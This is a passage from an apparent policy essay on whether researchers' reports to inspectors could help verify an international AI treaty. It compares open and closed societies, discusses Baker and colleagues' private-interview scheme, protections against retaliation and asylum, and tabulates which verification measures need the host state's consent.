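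The law also requires people in classified jobs to get approval before going abroad, and after they leave the job, the state still restricts their travel and employment for a period. The Ministry of State Security can also stop any citizen from leaving the country if it thinks they may harm national security once abroad.

### Secret projects in open societies

A democratic government could impose many of the same restrictions on its researchers by classifying an AI project. Portnoy pointed out that both American and Soviet law severely punished people who revealed national security information. Disclosing certain kinds of classified information can still lead to up to ten years in prison in the United States.

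Since 2017 Americans with access to classified information have also had to get approval for private trips abroad. They must report contact with foreign intelligence services, continuing close relationships with foreigners, and some kinds of worrying behaviour by colleagues. A cleared engineer who planned to meet foreign inspectors would have reason to fear both the security office and their own colleagues, much like the engineer in Hangzhou.

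Open and closed societies still differ greatly in what happens when someone does talk. In October 2001 the US National Security Agency began secretly monitoring some Americans' international communications without court warrants. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, told the *New York Times* about the programme in 2004, and it published the story in December 2005. The FBI searched his home, but prosecutors never charged him. A Chinese lawyer would have had no domestic newspaper willing to print such a story. Even so, the US public didn't hear about the programme for four years, a long time in AI research.

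A treaty should therefore consider how closed each project is, as well as each country. If it gave inspectors special access to staff at classified AI sites, the same rule should apply in Nevada and Sichuan, which would also make it easier for China to accept.

### If only one side's researchers can speak

The most serious objection to a duty to report is that it could expose only the more open party. Suppose American researchers would report 80 per cent of serious violations and Chinese researchers 10 per cent. If each government initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the other was cheating, a year without reports would lower China's estimate of American cheating to about 5 per cent, but the American estimate of Chinese cheating only to about 18 per cent.

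The United States would have good reason to complain about this, because it would have given China a valuable source of reassurance and received very little in return. It would also face more false reports and a greater risk of losing legitimate secrets.

But an American government that kept the agreement would have no violations of its own to expose, and it would benefit from learning about an American company that was cheating. China already learns a lot about American AI from the press, court cases and former employees, so a formal duty would add less to the imbalance than one would expect from the figures. Portnoy accepted a similar imbalance in his plan for multiple-warhead missiles.

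The gap may also be narrower for the projects that matter most. China would worry mainly about a classified American programme, whose staff would be much less free to speak than employees of OpenAI or Google.

The danger is that the open party might be reassured by the other side's silence. In the example, American estimates could fall to 5 per cent only if inspections, satellites and intelligence caught nearly 80 per cent of the Chinese violations that researchers failed to report. If they cannot, the United States should not accept limits whose secret violation would seriously endanger it.

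### Meeting inspectors in private

Baker and colleagues have the most detailed plan for reaching frightened staff. They point out that ordinary encryption does not help someone whose computer is compromised or whose screen is on camera. They suggest that an AI organisation regularly send its relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectorate has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the visit would not reveal who had talked. In 1963, Bowen suggested a simpler version, in which an international authority would regularly question leading scientists and engineers.

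During the visit, an employee could use a supervised computer to check the organisation's official declarations about their work. Representatives of both sides would be in the room but unable to see the screen. Checking the declarations could expose a violation that the employee had not recognised. For example, an engineer might see that the declaration leaves out a training run she worked on last spring. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance what inspectors could ask, and employees could tell their employer if an inspector went beyond the agreed questions.

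Baker and colleagues worry that this would be impractical for suppliers with around 100,000 employees, but the interviews themselves might be manageable. Two half-hour interviews a year with each of 500 people at an AI laboratory would take 500 hours, about a quarter of one inspector's working year. The same schedule for 100,000 people would take about 50 inspectors, plus interpreters and guards. Inspectors could also interview only a random sample.

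The harder problem is that a government could leave out the people who know about the violation, or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the staff list with published papers and test whether people had the knowledge their jobs required, and an employee could reveal that a colleague was missing. But workers at an undeclared laboratory would not be on any list. Baker and colleagues also accept that a determined state might compartmentalise the work and choose loyal staff well enough to defeat the scheme.

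A secure building also wouldn't protect people once they left it. Security officers could question everyone who had been inside, and some might confess under pressure. A threat against someone's parents would deter that person from reporting just as much in a room where no one could overhear.

### After someone has reported

The draft AI agreement would make retaliation a separate breach, and Portnoy suggested that inspectors make informal spot checks for it. But retaliation is easy to disguise. A government could charge a researcher with corruption or quietly deny her brother a promotion.

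The rule would be stronger if, for several years after meeting someone, inspectors could ask to see that person again, alone and within a few days. They could choose most of the names at random, so a request would not identify a reporter. If the government could not produce the person, other countries would have a clear fact to act on and would not need to prove why she had disappeared.

Asylum has worked in China mainly when the government agreed to it. In February 2012 Wang Lijun, a former police chief, spent about a day in the American consulate in Chengdu and then left in the custody of Chinese officials. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison for defection and other crimes. That April the activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and reached the American embassy in Beijing. After negotiations, he flew to New York with his wife and children. But a Chinese court later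 jailed his nephew for injuring officials who had raided the family home after the escape.

A treaty could require governments to let a reporter's family leave, but a government already breaking the treaty might break that promise too. It would be safer to move the family before the inspectorate acted on the report, if they had permission to travel. The travel restrictions on Chinese AI staff would make this very difficult.

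### What can other countries do without consent?

The table sets out which measures need the cooperation of the country under suspicion.

| Measure | Does it need the host state's consent? |
|---|---|
| Routine private meetings | Yes, the state has to send people and leave the building alone |
| Follow-up meetings to check for retaliation | Yes, but other countries can respond to a refusal |
| Contact abroad | Not for the conversation, but the state decides who can travel |
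| Asylum | Not to grant it, but usually to get the family out |
| Treating retaliation as a breach | Yes, when the state joins the treaty, but other parties can then judge for themselves |
| On-site inspection | Yes, in the treaty and again at the gate |
| Satellites and intelligence | No |

Of the three methods that rely on people, Baker and colleagues consider national intelligence the one that could work without the other side's cooperation. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Countries with weak intelligence services would have to rely on stronger ones, which could be biased or keep their best evidence secret.

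Human sources also risk prison or death. The *New York Times* reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 CIA sources between 2010 and 2012. Some investigators suspected a mole, while others thought China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with its sources.

In a closed society, then, an agreement would have to depend mainly on controls over AI chips, inspections and intelligence, with reports from researchers only an occasional supplement. The draft agreement caps challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, but negotiators could set a higher limit for countries, or classified programmes, whose staff could not meet inspectors in private. A government could reduce the extra inspections by allowing private meetings.
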